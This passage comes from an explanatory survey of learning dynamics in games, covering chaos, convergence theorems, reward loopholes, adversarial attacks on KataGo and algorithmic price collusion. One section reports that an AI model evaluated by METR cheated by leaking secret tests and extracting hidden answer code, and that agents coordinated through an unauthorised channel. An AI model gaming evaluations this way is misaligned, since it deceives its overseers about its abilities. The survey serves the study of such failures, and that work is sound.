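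Shapley's players used fictitious play, responding to the average of past actions. As Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017) recount in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, the time the players take to complete each lap of this cycle grows exponentially. Each stage lasts long enough to shift the average of all previous play, so the average also keeps cycling. The time average under the replicator equation converges to the same loop.

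Cycles of this kind are still predictable. In *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) give an efficient test for whether a cycle is stable, meaning that play follows it from a range of starting points and returns to it after small disturbances. They prove that the answer is the same for fictitious play and the replicator equation. An analyst can therefore show that learners will cycle, and in what order, without knowing exactly how they learn.

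### Random games

Shapley chose his payoffs to make a point. To find out how common such behaviour is, Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, drew the payoffs at random for two-player games with 50 actions per player. Their learners used multiplicative weights with a fading memory. Each action has a score Q, called its attraction, and the player chooses the action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ). After each step:

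new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + the action's payoff

The parameter α sets how fast old payoffs fade, and β sets how strongly the scores affect behaviour. In the reported simulations, β was 0.01. When α is zero, the learning rule is multiplicative weights with step size β. A third parameter, Γ, is the correlation between the two players' payoffs. It is −1 in a zero-sum game, 0 if the payoffs are unrelated and 1 if the players always receive the same payoff.

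What happens depends on Γ and on the ratio α/β. Combining Galla and Farmer's results with the follow-up by Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, gives this rough map:

| Payoffs | Short memory (large α/β) | Long memory (small α/β) |
|---|---|---|
| Positively correlated | A single fixed point | One of many fixed points |
| Nearly uncorrelated | A single fixed point | Often cycles |
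| Negatively correlated | A single fixed point | Chaos |

Learning agents can settle at a fixed point that is not a Nash equilibrium. In their study of games with two actions per player, Pangallo and colleagues show that players who forget quickly or respond weakly to payoffs end up choosing almost at random, which may be far from any equilibrium. Players who react quickly converge in games like the prisoner's dilemma, where one equilibrium stands out, and reach one of several equilibria in coordination games. In games like matching pennies, they commonly cycle or show simple, nearly cyclical chaos.

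Chaos means that small differences between starting points grow until the paths are unrelated. If an error doubles every 10 rounds, knowing the starting probabilities to one part in a million allows a forecast of about 200 rounds, and knowing them to one part in a trillion extends it only to about 400. In Galla and Farmer's most chaotic games, an action's probability could be high for a short burst and then fall as low as 10^(−72) for a long period.

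Galla and Farmer also measured the dimension of the chaos, which is roughly the number of independent quantities needed to describe the motion. When the dimension is low, an observer can search the record for a moment that resembles the present and see what happened next. This method fails when the dimension is high, because close matches are so rare that no realistic amount of data would contain enough of them. Galla and Farmer therefore conjecture that some games are unlearnable by any method that relies on past play. They found the highest dimensions when memories were long and payoffs were moderately opposed, at a Γ of about −0.6, and say they don't know why.

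Sanders and colleagues then added players. The range of settings in which play always converges to a single fixed point shrinks to nothing as the number of players goes to infinity. If the players' interests conflict, play becomes chaotic in settings where it converged with fewer players. If their interests agree, the number of possible fixed points grows, so an analyst can expect play to settle without knowing where. In two-player zero-sum games, chaos appears only in the limit where α/β goes to zero, but with three or more players it occurs over a range of α/β values.

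Most of the evidence on games with many players is mathematical. A game with ten players and ten actions each has 10^11 payoffs, too many for routine simulation, so Sanders and colleagues calculated the boundary approximately for games with infinitely many actions and checked it against small cases. Galla and Farmer note that values of α and β fitted to people's behaviour in laboratory games lie near or inside the chaotic region, although most of those games had few actions. The maps let one estimate from the payoffs and learning parameters whether play will settle, even when one can't predict what the players will do.

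### Games in which no rule converges

In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) prove that no learning rule can always find a Nash equilibrium if it turns the players' current probabilities into the next ones continuously, with no randomness and no memory of earlier play. They use a strong definition of success, in which every path leads to the set of Nash equilibria, the equilibria stay at rest, and play never cycles or drifts from one equilibrium to another.

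The counterexample is a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a six-sided loop. The space of all strategies has no hole. A rule that carried every point of this space to the loop, while leaving the loop alone, would be like shrinking a drumskin onto its rim without tearing it, which is impossible, so some starting points must lead elsewhere.

Such a game is degenerate, meaning it depends on exact ties between payoffs, and a slight change to the payoffs would break the loop. Milionis and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem about approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating. With payoffs between 0 and 1, their numerical results extend the impossibility to every ε up to about 0.09. The impossibility holds for a set of games with positive measure, so a game drawn at random has some chance of being one of them.

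In *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026) find the same obstacle in games where each player chooses three numbers between 0 and 1. The players look only for small local improvements, as gradient-based machine learning does. The theorem covers methods that use momentum or a limited memory, and it still holds if the payoffs change slightly. It doesn't cover random methods or methods that move toward one chosen equilibrium.

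For games without ties, convergent rules do exist. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, describe an almost trivial one: pick an equilibrium and move towards it in a straight line. But computing even the first step is as hard as finding an equilibrium, and computer scientists believe no efficient algorithm can do that in every game. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that every convergent rule has steps this hard to compute. If they are right, a rule with easily computed steps that reached equilibrium in all games, however slowly, would imply that an efficient algorithm for finding equilibria exists.

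They prove versions of this conjecture for two families of rules, and for rules that come with an easily computed measure of progress. The general conjecture remains open, and they show that a common style of proof is unlikely to settle it. If it is true, the obstacle would be computational rather than topological. An analyst could then know that a convergent rule exists for a game and still have no reason to expect any practical learner to follow it.

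### Where convergence is certain

Learning can still converge in particular kinds of games. The best-known are potential games, which Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1996. In these games, a single function, the potential, changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff does whenever that player alone changes its action. Suppose that four drivers choose between two roads, and that a journey takes as many minutes as there are drivers on the road. A road with n drivers gets a score of 1 + 2 + … + n, and the two roads' scores are added together. If three drivers take one road and one takes the other, the total is 6 + 1 = 7. If one of the three switches roads, its journey falls from 3 minutes to 2, and the total falls by the same amount, to 3 + 3 = 6. If drivers keep making improvements one at a time, the total keeps falling, so they can't cycle and must stop at an equilibrium.

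Learners that all adjust at once also need small steps to settle down. Suppose a large population of drivers chooses between two roads, and the time on each road equals the share of drivers using it. Under multiplicative weights with step size η, a small deviation d from an even split becomes about (1 − η/2)d the next day. With η at 1 the deviation halves, but with η at 5 it becomes −1.5d, so the drivers overshoot by more each day. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* argues that the classical convergence guarantees avoid this by shrinking the steps as the greatest possible congestion grows, which makes drivers in a large population almost unresponsive to delays.

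With larger learning steps, even a game with two roads can become chaotic. *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2026) shows that many long-run averages can still be computed in this case. The paper works out how often a chaotic path visits each region of the strategy space, then uses these frequencies to calculate average payoffs, travel costs and regret. Some versions of the game have more than one such set of frequencies, or have chaos from some starting points and a regular cycle from others. In those versions, the averages depend on where play began.

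### Imitating anything, including a computer

*Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2021) shows that learners who don't reach an equilibrium can do almost anything. For essentially any smooth system of equations, one can construct a two-player game in which the replicator equation follows that system as closely as one likes. In one example, the players trace the Lorenz attractor, the butterfly-shaped path that became a symbol of chaos in weather models. The players have no regret throughout, so the guarantee about coarse correlated equilibria still holds, but it is very little help in predicting their path.

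A year later, in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2022), the same researchers constructed a game in which the replicator equation can simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. The starting point encodes a program and its input, and play enters a certain region if and only if the program halts with a certain output. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will halt, so none can decide for every starting point in this game whether play will ever reach a given region. According to Andrade and colleagues, the same is true of whether learners ever come close to an equilibrium.

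The theorem rules out only a method that predicts long-run play in every case. Researchers can still analyse particular games, and they can predict short-term play by following the equation for, say, a million steps. The construction also relies on continuous time and unlimited precision. For multiplicative weights, which updates in discrete steps, the result covers only simulations of Turing machines with bounded resources, and the unbounded case is still open.

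### Forecasting from preferences

Universality concerns how play moves, but the preference graph is a promising tool for studying where play can end up. The graph has a point for each combination of actions, and an arrow from one combination to another if a single player can make the change without ending up worse off. A sink equilibrium is a set of combinations that no arrow leaves and in which following arrows can lead from any combination to any other. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only sink equilibrium is mutual defection. In Shapley's game it is the cycle of six combinations, and in matching pennies it is all four combinations.

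Biggar and Shames proved that every attractor of the replicator equation contains at least one sink equilibrium, a result recounted in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (2025). The number of attractors is therefore finite and at most the number of sink equilibria, however complicated the motion inside them. In *Swim till You Sink* (2024), Hakim, Milionis and colleagues show how to find the sinks in time nearly proportional to the size of the payoff table, then use a random walk along the arrows to forecast how likely play is to end up in each one. If one change of strategy would gain a player 1 point and another would gain a player 3 points, the walk takes them with probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4. But payoff tables grow very quickly with the number of players, and finding the sinks is intractable for some games that have a more compact description.

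The graph records only which of two outcomes a player prefers, and researchers conjectured that this was enough to determine the attractors exactly. It isn't, as Biggar and Papadimitriou have since proved. Abbadi and colleagues map out how much preferences do determine, for a broad family of no-regret learners in continuous time that includes the replicator equation:

- If a set of strategies is stable, no player can profitably leave the combinations of actions it contains. An analyst can therefore use the graph to rule out candidates.
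- If the set consists of all the combinations that remain when each player is restricted to certain actions, this condition is also sufficient. Preferences then settle the matter.
- For other sets it is not sufficient. In a game with three players and two actions each, they construct a set that no player has a reason to leave, yet learners that start close to it drift away.

In the last case, the sizes of the payoffs matter as well as their order. Two designers could rank every outcome identically but choose different numbers for the rewards, and their learners could behave differently in the long run. Abbadi and colleagues give a condition on the payoffs that guarantees stability, but learning can also be stable when the condition isn't met, and no one has yet fully described the attractors.

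### Worst cases and typical games

Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved that no simple learning rule reaches a pure equilibrium, in which nobody randomises, in every game that has one. A simple rule here uses only the player's own preferences and the last round of play. Their theorem doesn't show how many games cause such failures. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question for games without ties that have a pure equilibrium and many more players than actions per player. In all but a tiny fraction of these games, a sequence of best responses leads from any combination of actions that isn't a pure equilibrium to every pure equilibrium. The fraction of exceptions shrinks exponentially as players are added.

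A very simple learner can exploit this. In each round, every player repeats its last action with some probability and otherwise switches to its best response. Because the repeats are random, the players eventually move in an order that leads to an equilibrium, and then they stay there. Potential games, by contrast, are extremely rare in this population, so convergence is far more common than the classical theory would lead one to expect.

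Sanders and colleagues found that convergence to a single point disappears as players are added, which seems to conflict with this result, but the two studies cover different learners and games. The learners in Sanders and colleagues' study adjust smoothly, remember the past and never pause at random, and the calculation is for games with very many actions. Johnston and colleagues count only games that have a pure equilibrium, and they note that with a fixed number of players and very many actions, the well-connected games no longer make up nearly all of the total. Their theorem also doesn't establish how long convergence takes, or which equilibrium play will reach when there are several.

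Both groups sample games at random, but the games people build have structure. Road networks are close to potential games, for example, and poker is zero-sum. The Turing-machine game is at the opposite extreme from a random game, because its payoffs are designed to encode a computation and would not arise in a market by accident. The chaos results are harder to dismiss because they need no special construction and hold over wide ranges of payoffs and learning parameters.

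## Why do learned agents find loopholes that their designers missed?

Theorists can start from a complete payoff table, but the designer of a computer game or a coding test has none, and a learner may find a high-scoring way to play that the designer never considered. The repeated prisoner's dilemma has such a loophole, and it is simple enough to work out by hand.

### A loophole in tit for two tats

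Tit for two tats defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row, so one accidental defection doesn't start a cycle of retaliation. Anyone checking the rule would probably try it against familiar opponents first, and those matches reveal no problem. It cooperates throughout with tit for tat, an unconditional cooperator or a copy of itself, and both players earn 3 points a round. Against a program that always defects, it loses the first two rounds and then defects for good.

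However, an opponent that defects every other round never triggers the punishment. It earns 5 points when it defects and 3 when it cooperates, an average of 4, while tit for two tats averages only 1.5. Taiji and Ikegami's player found this pattern with a model of its opponent, but a Q-learner needs no model. Let the learner's state be the number of times it has just defected in a row, and let its discount factor be 0.9. If it keeps trying both actions in every state, its estimates converge to these values:

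| Defections in a row so far | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.5 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 39.5 | 37.8 |
| 2 or more | 36.5 | 33.8 |

At first, a second defection looks as good as the first, because both earn 5 points immediately. But the second takes the learner to the bottom row, where it can earn only 0 or 1 in the next round. As the learner updates its estimates, the low values in that row gradually reduce the estimate for a second defection. Once that estimate falls below the one for cooperating, the learner alternates between defecting and cooperating, even though nobody has told it that its opponent forgives single defections.

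With three states and two actions in each, the learner has eight possible policies, and these produce only four patterns of play. Their long-run averages are:

| Pattern the player repeats | Points a round against tit for two tats | Points a round against tit for tat |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4 | 2.5 |
| Defect, defect, cooperate | 3.33 | 2 |
| Defect | 1 | 1 |

A longer pattern cannot beat alternation, because tit for two tats depends only on the last two moves. Alternation fails against tit for tat, which retaliates in the next round, when the learner has gone back to cooperating, so the learner earns 5 and then 0. The same Q-learner would learn to cooperate with tit for tat, so the loophole is in the opponent's rule, not the learning algorithm.

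### Why search finds what designers miss

An analyst who worked through the four patterns would find this loophole as surely as the learner does. A larger game has too many patterns for anyone to check them all. A learner can't try them all either, but it doesn't need to, because each small gain in reward steers its later trials towards more rewarding behaviour. M-FOS learned extortion in this way.

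Designers check the behaviours that come to mind. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of accounts of surprising AI behaviour, that designers tend to expect an agent to approach a task much as a person would, and so leave many constraints unstated. Human players supply those constraints from common sense, but an agent faces only the ones written into the code.

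A stronger search can also find loopholes that weaker ones missed. One task in the dungeon game NetHack requires the player to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. Researchers trained an agent with an additional reward based on a language model's judgments of progress in the game. The agent succeeded in 40 per cent of its attempts, but it never left the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mold, which makes the player hallucinate, so that monsters appear as other characters. It then waited until a monster next to it looked like the Oracle, and the scoring code accepted the match. According to Dharna and colleagues, earlier learning methods had not found this trick in the same environment, so the absence of earlier exploits was little evidence that the task was sound.

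### Flaws in the reward and flaws in the environment

Dharna and colleagues divide loopholes into two overlapping groups, flawed rewards and flawed environments. With a flawed reward, the agent plays within the intended mechanics, but the scoring rewards the wrong behavior, as when a pricing agent rewarded only for profit learns to collude. With a flawed environment, the reward may be reasonable, but the software allows something its designers thought impossible. Designers usually correct a flawed reward by changing what earns points, and a flawed environment by fixing the software.

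Learned agents found a loophole in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, which Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues introduced in 2019. It stages small battles from the video game StarCraft II, with a separate learning agent controlling each unit. To guide the learning, the designers rewarded damage to an enemy's health or shields, but the shields of one race, the Protoss, regenerate. Suppose a Protoss unit has 100 health points and 50 shield points, and each point of damage earns one point of reward. Killing the unit straight away earns 150. Letting its shield recover and breaking it again earns another 50 each time. Samvelyan reports that the agents learned to do this instead of finishing off their enemies.

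In other experiments on the same benchmark, without the reward for damage, the agents' scores rose and the researchers thought training was going well. When they watched the battles, they saw the agents had learned to run out of the area where the learning software controlled them. Control then passed to StarCraft's built-in computer player, which fought quite competently. The researchers closed this loophole by changing how the software handled the boundary. If they had instead penalised the agents for leaving, the same behaviour would have counted as a flaw in the reward, which is why Dharna and colleagues call the line between the two groups "fuzzy".

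When several agents learn together, one can earn reward by exploiting another in a way the designers missed. PAIRED, a training method that Dennis and colleagues published in 2020, uses three learners: a level generator and two players, the protagonist and the antagonist. The generator's reward is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's. It gets no reward for an impossible level, because both players fail, or for a trivial one, because both succeed. In theory, the generator should therefore produce difficult but solvable levels from which the protagonist can learn.

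Dennis and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated robot, where the generator could change a joint's resistance while a player was moving. Training failed. The generator appeared to tell the two players apart and apply much stronger forces to the protagonist. For example, if both players would score 60 under equal treatment, the generator would earn nothing, but it would earn 70 by holding the protagonist down to 10 and helping the other player to 80. The protagonist would learn little from this.

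The researchers never fully established how the generator recognised the players. Once the players began to move differently, the robot's position alone may have been enough for the generator to identify them. The antagonist may also have learned to return to positions that the generator could recognise. The reward favoured collusion between the generator and the antagonist, but it is unknown whether the antagonist played an active part.

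### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) documents an earlier case in much more detail. Two teams of agents learned to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with boxes and ramps that they could move and lock in place. The hiders gained a point if the seekers could see none of them and lost a point otherwise, and the seekers' scoring was the reverse. The agents received no reward for using the objects.

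| Games played in training | What the agents had learned |
|---|---|
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the play area |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

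Baker and colleagues had expected the locked ramps to be the last stage and hadn't anticipated box riding, although their own software contained everything it required. An agent could push itself in any direction even when it wasn't touching the ground, and it could grab the box it was standing on, so pushing itself also moved the box. The agents had played about 91 billion time steps, at 240 per game, by the time this strategy emerged.

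The agents found other loopholes too. Dharna and colleagues recount that in an early version, the playground had no edges, and the hiders won every game by picking up a wall and running away behind it forever. The researchers added boundaries and a penalty for going too far outside them. The hiders later learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that made it pass through the wall, out of the seekers' reach.

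The sequence of strategies was fairly repeatable. Baker and colleagues reported results from three training runs and found that the stages emerged reliably as long as the playground's layout varied enough, with fewer stages appearing when it varied less. After seeing one run, a researcher could forecast much of the next, even though the designers' forecast before the first run had been wrong.

### Weak spots in superhuman Go programs

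The hide-and-seek agents exploited software that people had written. A learned policy can have weak spots too, and they are harder to find because no person wrote the policy and it is hard to read. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weak spots in KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. They froze KataGo, which had learned by playing against itself, and trained a second program, the attacker, solely to beat it. The attacker could run KataGo's neural network on any position but had no access to its weights.

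The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without lookahead. Training the attacker took 0.13 per cent as much computing power as training KataGo. The attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, so it could end the game while ahead under the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then wrote a rule by hand that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version.

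When they repeated the training against the defended program, the new attacker found an unrelated weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, and its estimate often fell only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the original KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. Even at 10 million positions per move, the attacker won 72 per cent of 50 games.

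Even amateurs could beat the attacker at Go. People had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before. They also tried several hand-written attacks, and none worked well against the defended version. Once the ring attack existed, it was easy to copy. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned it from game records and won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

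In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that a small share of games started with the ring attack already under way. The original attacker soon won almost no games, but Wang and colleagues retrained it and it began winning again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and built their own defended version by alternately training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds.

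| Defended program | Attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, new variant | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |

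In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then needs to capture one back, which a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids. Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's neural network with a different type, a vision transformer, and ring attacks still beat the program. They suspect self-play is at fault, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never see the positions that expose its mistakes.

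The defences did work against fixed attacks. In the nine-round experiment, each defender quickly learned to win more than 95 per cent of its games against the attacker it had trained on. The result was therefore predictable against any known attacker, but not against one that was still learning. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining the network cut successful attacks on its main weak spot by 96 per cent, from 36,610 to 1,339. A new learning attacker then found another weak spot, which accounted for most of its successes.

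### When loopholes spoil the measurement

Loopholes can also undermine the tests used to predict what an agent can do. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

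The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the lowest estimate roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. To judge the model's abilities, METR instead relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. OpenAI had the right to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not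 change its conclusions.

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol after its training had finished, and the model found these exploits while working on the tasks. An agent whose training has ended can therefore discover new loopholes as well as use those it learned earlier. In August 2026, METR also reported that AI agents in another evaluation had coordinated through an unauthorised channel.

### How much the anecdotes prove

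Reports of loopholes may make them seem more common than they are, because people remember strange cases and forget ordinary ones. Dharna and colleagues chose their 26 accounts, 16 of them newly documented, because they were surprising. Nobody counted the training runs in which nothing odd happened, so the collection can't show how often learners find loopholes. The Go results include rates, but only for how often a purpose-built attacker beats one family of programs, and Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. METR found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same setup, but it gives no figure and thinks that the prompts and task wording can affect the rate.

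The cases are better evidence that loopholes don't depend on one algorithm or one careless designer. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated humanoid that learned to slide along on its hips, with its feet hardly touching the ground. An earlier evolutionary search, which works quite differently, found that a six-legged robot could walk upside down without using its feet. In Go, skilled researchers who knew what kind of attack to expect tried three defences, and new attackers beat all of them.

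Hand-written programs have bugs too, and most of the loopholes in these cases began as human mistakes in tit for two tats, the hide-and-seek playground and the software around StarCraft. But a fixed strategy runs into a bug only if its rule happens to lead there. Tit for tat could play tit for two tats a million times without exposing the weakness in tit for two tats. A learner moves towards a bug if exploiting it increases its reward, so a flaw that has been harmless for years can start causing harm when a learner arrives.

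This tendency also makes learners somewhat easier to predict, because an analyst can use the reward to infer which bugs they would exploit. In a small game, the analyst can find those bugs by computing the best response, as with the four patterns for tit for two tats. Go has about 10^172 possible states, far too many for this computation. Training an attacker gives only a minimum estimate of a program's weakness, because an attacker may fail as a result of learning badly. Three of the nine attackers in Tseng and colleagues' experiment had relatively poor results against the defenders they trained on, which made those defenders look robust. The ninth attacker, which trained for longer, beat all of those defenders.

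## How do independent learners reach equilibria that nobody designed?

Two learners can settle into an arrangement that benefits both, even though nobody told them to cooperate and they can't communicate. Economists have studied this most closely in simulated markets, where pairs of learning programs tend to end up charging high prices. Researchers can read every number these programs have learned but still disagree about what keeps the prices high.

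### A market with two sellers

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, built what has become the standard experiment. Two sellers offer similar products, each of which costs 1 to make, and they set their prices at the same moment, period after period. If the prices are p1 and p2, the first seller's sales are:

sales = e^((2 − p1)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p1)/0.25) + e^((2 − p2)/0.25) + 1]

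The 2 is the quality of the products, the 0.25 reflects how different customers find them, and the final 1 represents customers who buy neither. A seller's profit is its sales multiplied by the difference between its price and its cost. Some pairs of prices give these profits:

| Prices | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.47 and 1.47 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| 1.78 and 1.78 | 0.322 | 0.322 |
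| 1.62 and 1.78 | 0.354 | 0.238 |
| 1.92 and 1.92 | 0.337 | 0.337 |

The top row is the Nash equilibrium of a single round, and the bottom row is what a monopolist selling both products would charge. At prices between these two, the sellers face a prisoner's dilemma. Both earn more at 1.78 than at 1.47, but either can raise its profit for a period by undercutting the other.

Economists call prices above the one-round equilibrium supracompetitive. The collusion index places the average price on a scale from 0 (the equilibrium price) to 1 (the monopoly price), and the profit gain does the same for profits. The two can differ a good deal because profits rise very little as prices approach the monopoly level. When both sellers charge 1.78, for example, the index is 0.67 but the profit gain is 0.87.

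### How the sellers learn

Each seller is a Q-learner that chooses among 15 prices, from 1.43 to 1.97. Its state is the pair of prices from the previous period, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 states, and its table holds 225 × 15 = 3,375 estimates. With a learning rate of 0.15 and a discount factor of 0.95, the seller updates one of them after each period:

new Q(s, p) = 0.85 × old Q(s, p) + 0.15 × (profit + 0.95 × highest estimate in the next state)

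Suppose both sellers have been charging 1.78, and one seller's estimate of the value of doing so again is 6. The update gives 0.85 × 6 + 0.15 × (0.322 + 0.95 × 6), or 6.003. If nothing changes, the estimate rises slowly to about 6.45, the value of earning 0.322 a period forever.

Cutting the price to 1.62 would earn the seller an extra 0.031 immediately, but it will still prefer 1.78 if its best estimate for the state after the cut is more than about 0.5 per cent below 6.45. A threat of punishment could appear in the table only as this small shortfall. Much of the dispute is about whether the shortfall is accurate, because the other seller would respond with low prices, or an error that the seller never corrects.

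The sellers start by choosing prices at random and gradually stop. In the main experiment, the probability of a random price is still 67 per cent after 100,000 periods but only 2 per cent after a million. A run ends when neither seller's preferred price in any state has changed for 100,000 periods. Nearly every run settled in this way, although no theorem guaranteed it, since each seller was learning while the other's behaviour kept changing.

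The sellers learned to charge high prices. Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, and the average profit gain was always between 70 and 90 per cent. In the main experiment of 1,000 runs, it was 85 per cent, but it fell to 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per cent with four. The details varied much more than the averages. Both sellers settled on the same constant price in only 28 per cent of runs. In another 37 per cent they settled on two different constant prices, and in the rest their prices cycled.

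### The price-cut test

Economists count high prices as collusion only when a scheme of rewards and punishments makes undercutting unprofitable. Two sellers that each charged 1.78 whatever the other charged would have no such scheme, so either could profit by undercutting the other.

Calvano and colleagues took sellers that had finished learning and forced one to cut its price for a single period. From then on, both followed their learned strategies. If they had been charging 1.78, the other seller typically responded by cutting its price to about 1.54. In most cases prices were back to normal after five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the first seller's discounted profits by 3 to 4 per cent on average, and it was unprofitable more than 95 per cent of the time.

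After a small forced price cut, both sellers lowered their prices further in the next period before raising them again. Calvano and colleagues argue that this would be hard to explain if prices were just drifting back to a resting point. The sellers also priced more competitively when punishment was impossible or pointless. Without memory of past prices, their profit gain was modest, and with a discount factor of 0.35 it fell to 16 per cent.

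In 50.5 per cent of runs, the sellers reached an on-path Nash equilibrium, meaning that at the prices they actually charged, each played a best response to the other's strategy. They very rarely reached the more demanding equilibrium in which this is also true after every possible deviation. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the sellers had learned to collude by trial and error, and that the punishments they had learned kept prices high.

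### An audit of frozen pairs

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 co-trained pairs, each made up of two sellers that learned by playing each other. After two million periods they switched off the learning and the random trials. The average collusion index was 0.67. They then ran a series of tests on the frozen policies:

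| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Force one seller to cut its price | The partner cuts its price in 1,013 of 1,024 pairs |
| Force one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level | The partner cuts its price in 960 of 1,024 pairs |
| Follow play from all 225 states | 914 of 1,024 pairs always end up in the same place |
| Match each seller with a grim trigger program | 1,577 of 2,048 sellers undercut it within four periods |
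| Match sellers from different training runs | The index falls from 0.67 to 0.13 |

The one-period price cut was again unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs, which confirms the earlier finding. But the partner reacted to a price increase in much the same way as to a cut, even though an increase helps it. It cut its price to about 1.51, and both sellers then returned to their usual prices. Andréa Epivent and Xavier Lambin had found this in 2024.

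Lopes de Moraes and De Losso explain the similar reactions by working out where every state leads. Two frozen sellers are a pair of finite machines, so Rubinstein's argument applies and they must end in a cycle, which may be a single pair of prices. If play returns to that cycle from nearby states, the cycle is an attractor, and all the states that lead to it form its basin. In 914 pairs, there was only one attractor, and its basin contained all 225 states. Prices in these pairs return to normal after any disturbance, so their return isn't evidence that the sellers recognised and punished a violation. The dip after a small cut isn't evidence of this either, because a path among 225 separate states need not move steadily towards its end point.

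Training did make prices return to their earlier level more often and faster. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled the tables with random numbers instead, prices returned 70 per cent of the time and took 14 periods, compared with 99 per cent and 5 periods for trained pairs.

These results weaken the case for punishment but don't refute it, because a genuine punisher can behave in the same way. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, describe a frozen Q-learner for a simpler market with six prices, from 0 to 5, in which customers buy from the cheaper seller and pay at most 4. It learned a version of Pavlov. It charges 4 if both sellers charged 4 in the previous round or both charged 1, and otherwise it charges 1. Two copies that meet are both charging 4 within two rounds from any starting state, so there is one attractor, and its basin contains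 every state. The rule also drops to 1 if the other seller raises its price to 5. Yet it does punish undercutting. A rival that charges 3 earns 180 instead of 120 in that round but only 30 in the next, so it makes 210 over the two rounds instead of 240.

Nobody wrote that rule, and Normann and colleagues note that nobody can profitably exploit it. (When participants in a laboratory market could choose whether to use it, though, prices in the last game were lower than in a market without it.) Q-learning can therefore discover real punishment, at least when the table has 216 entries rather than 3,375. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two punishing strategies by hand that fit in the larger table, so its format wasn't what prevented the sellers from learning one.

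Grim trigger never returns to cooperation after a price cut, so most of the frozen sellers lost the chance to cooperate with it by cutting their prices. This is stronger evidence that their strategies are narrow than that they contain no punishment, because a seller that had settled at other prices with its partner had little training in the state where these matches began.

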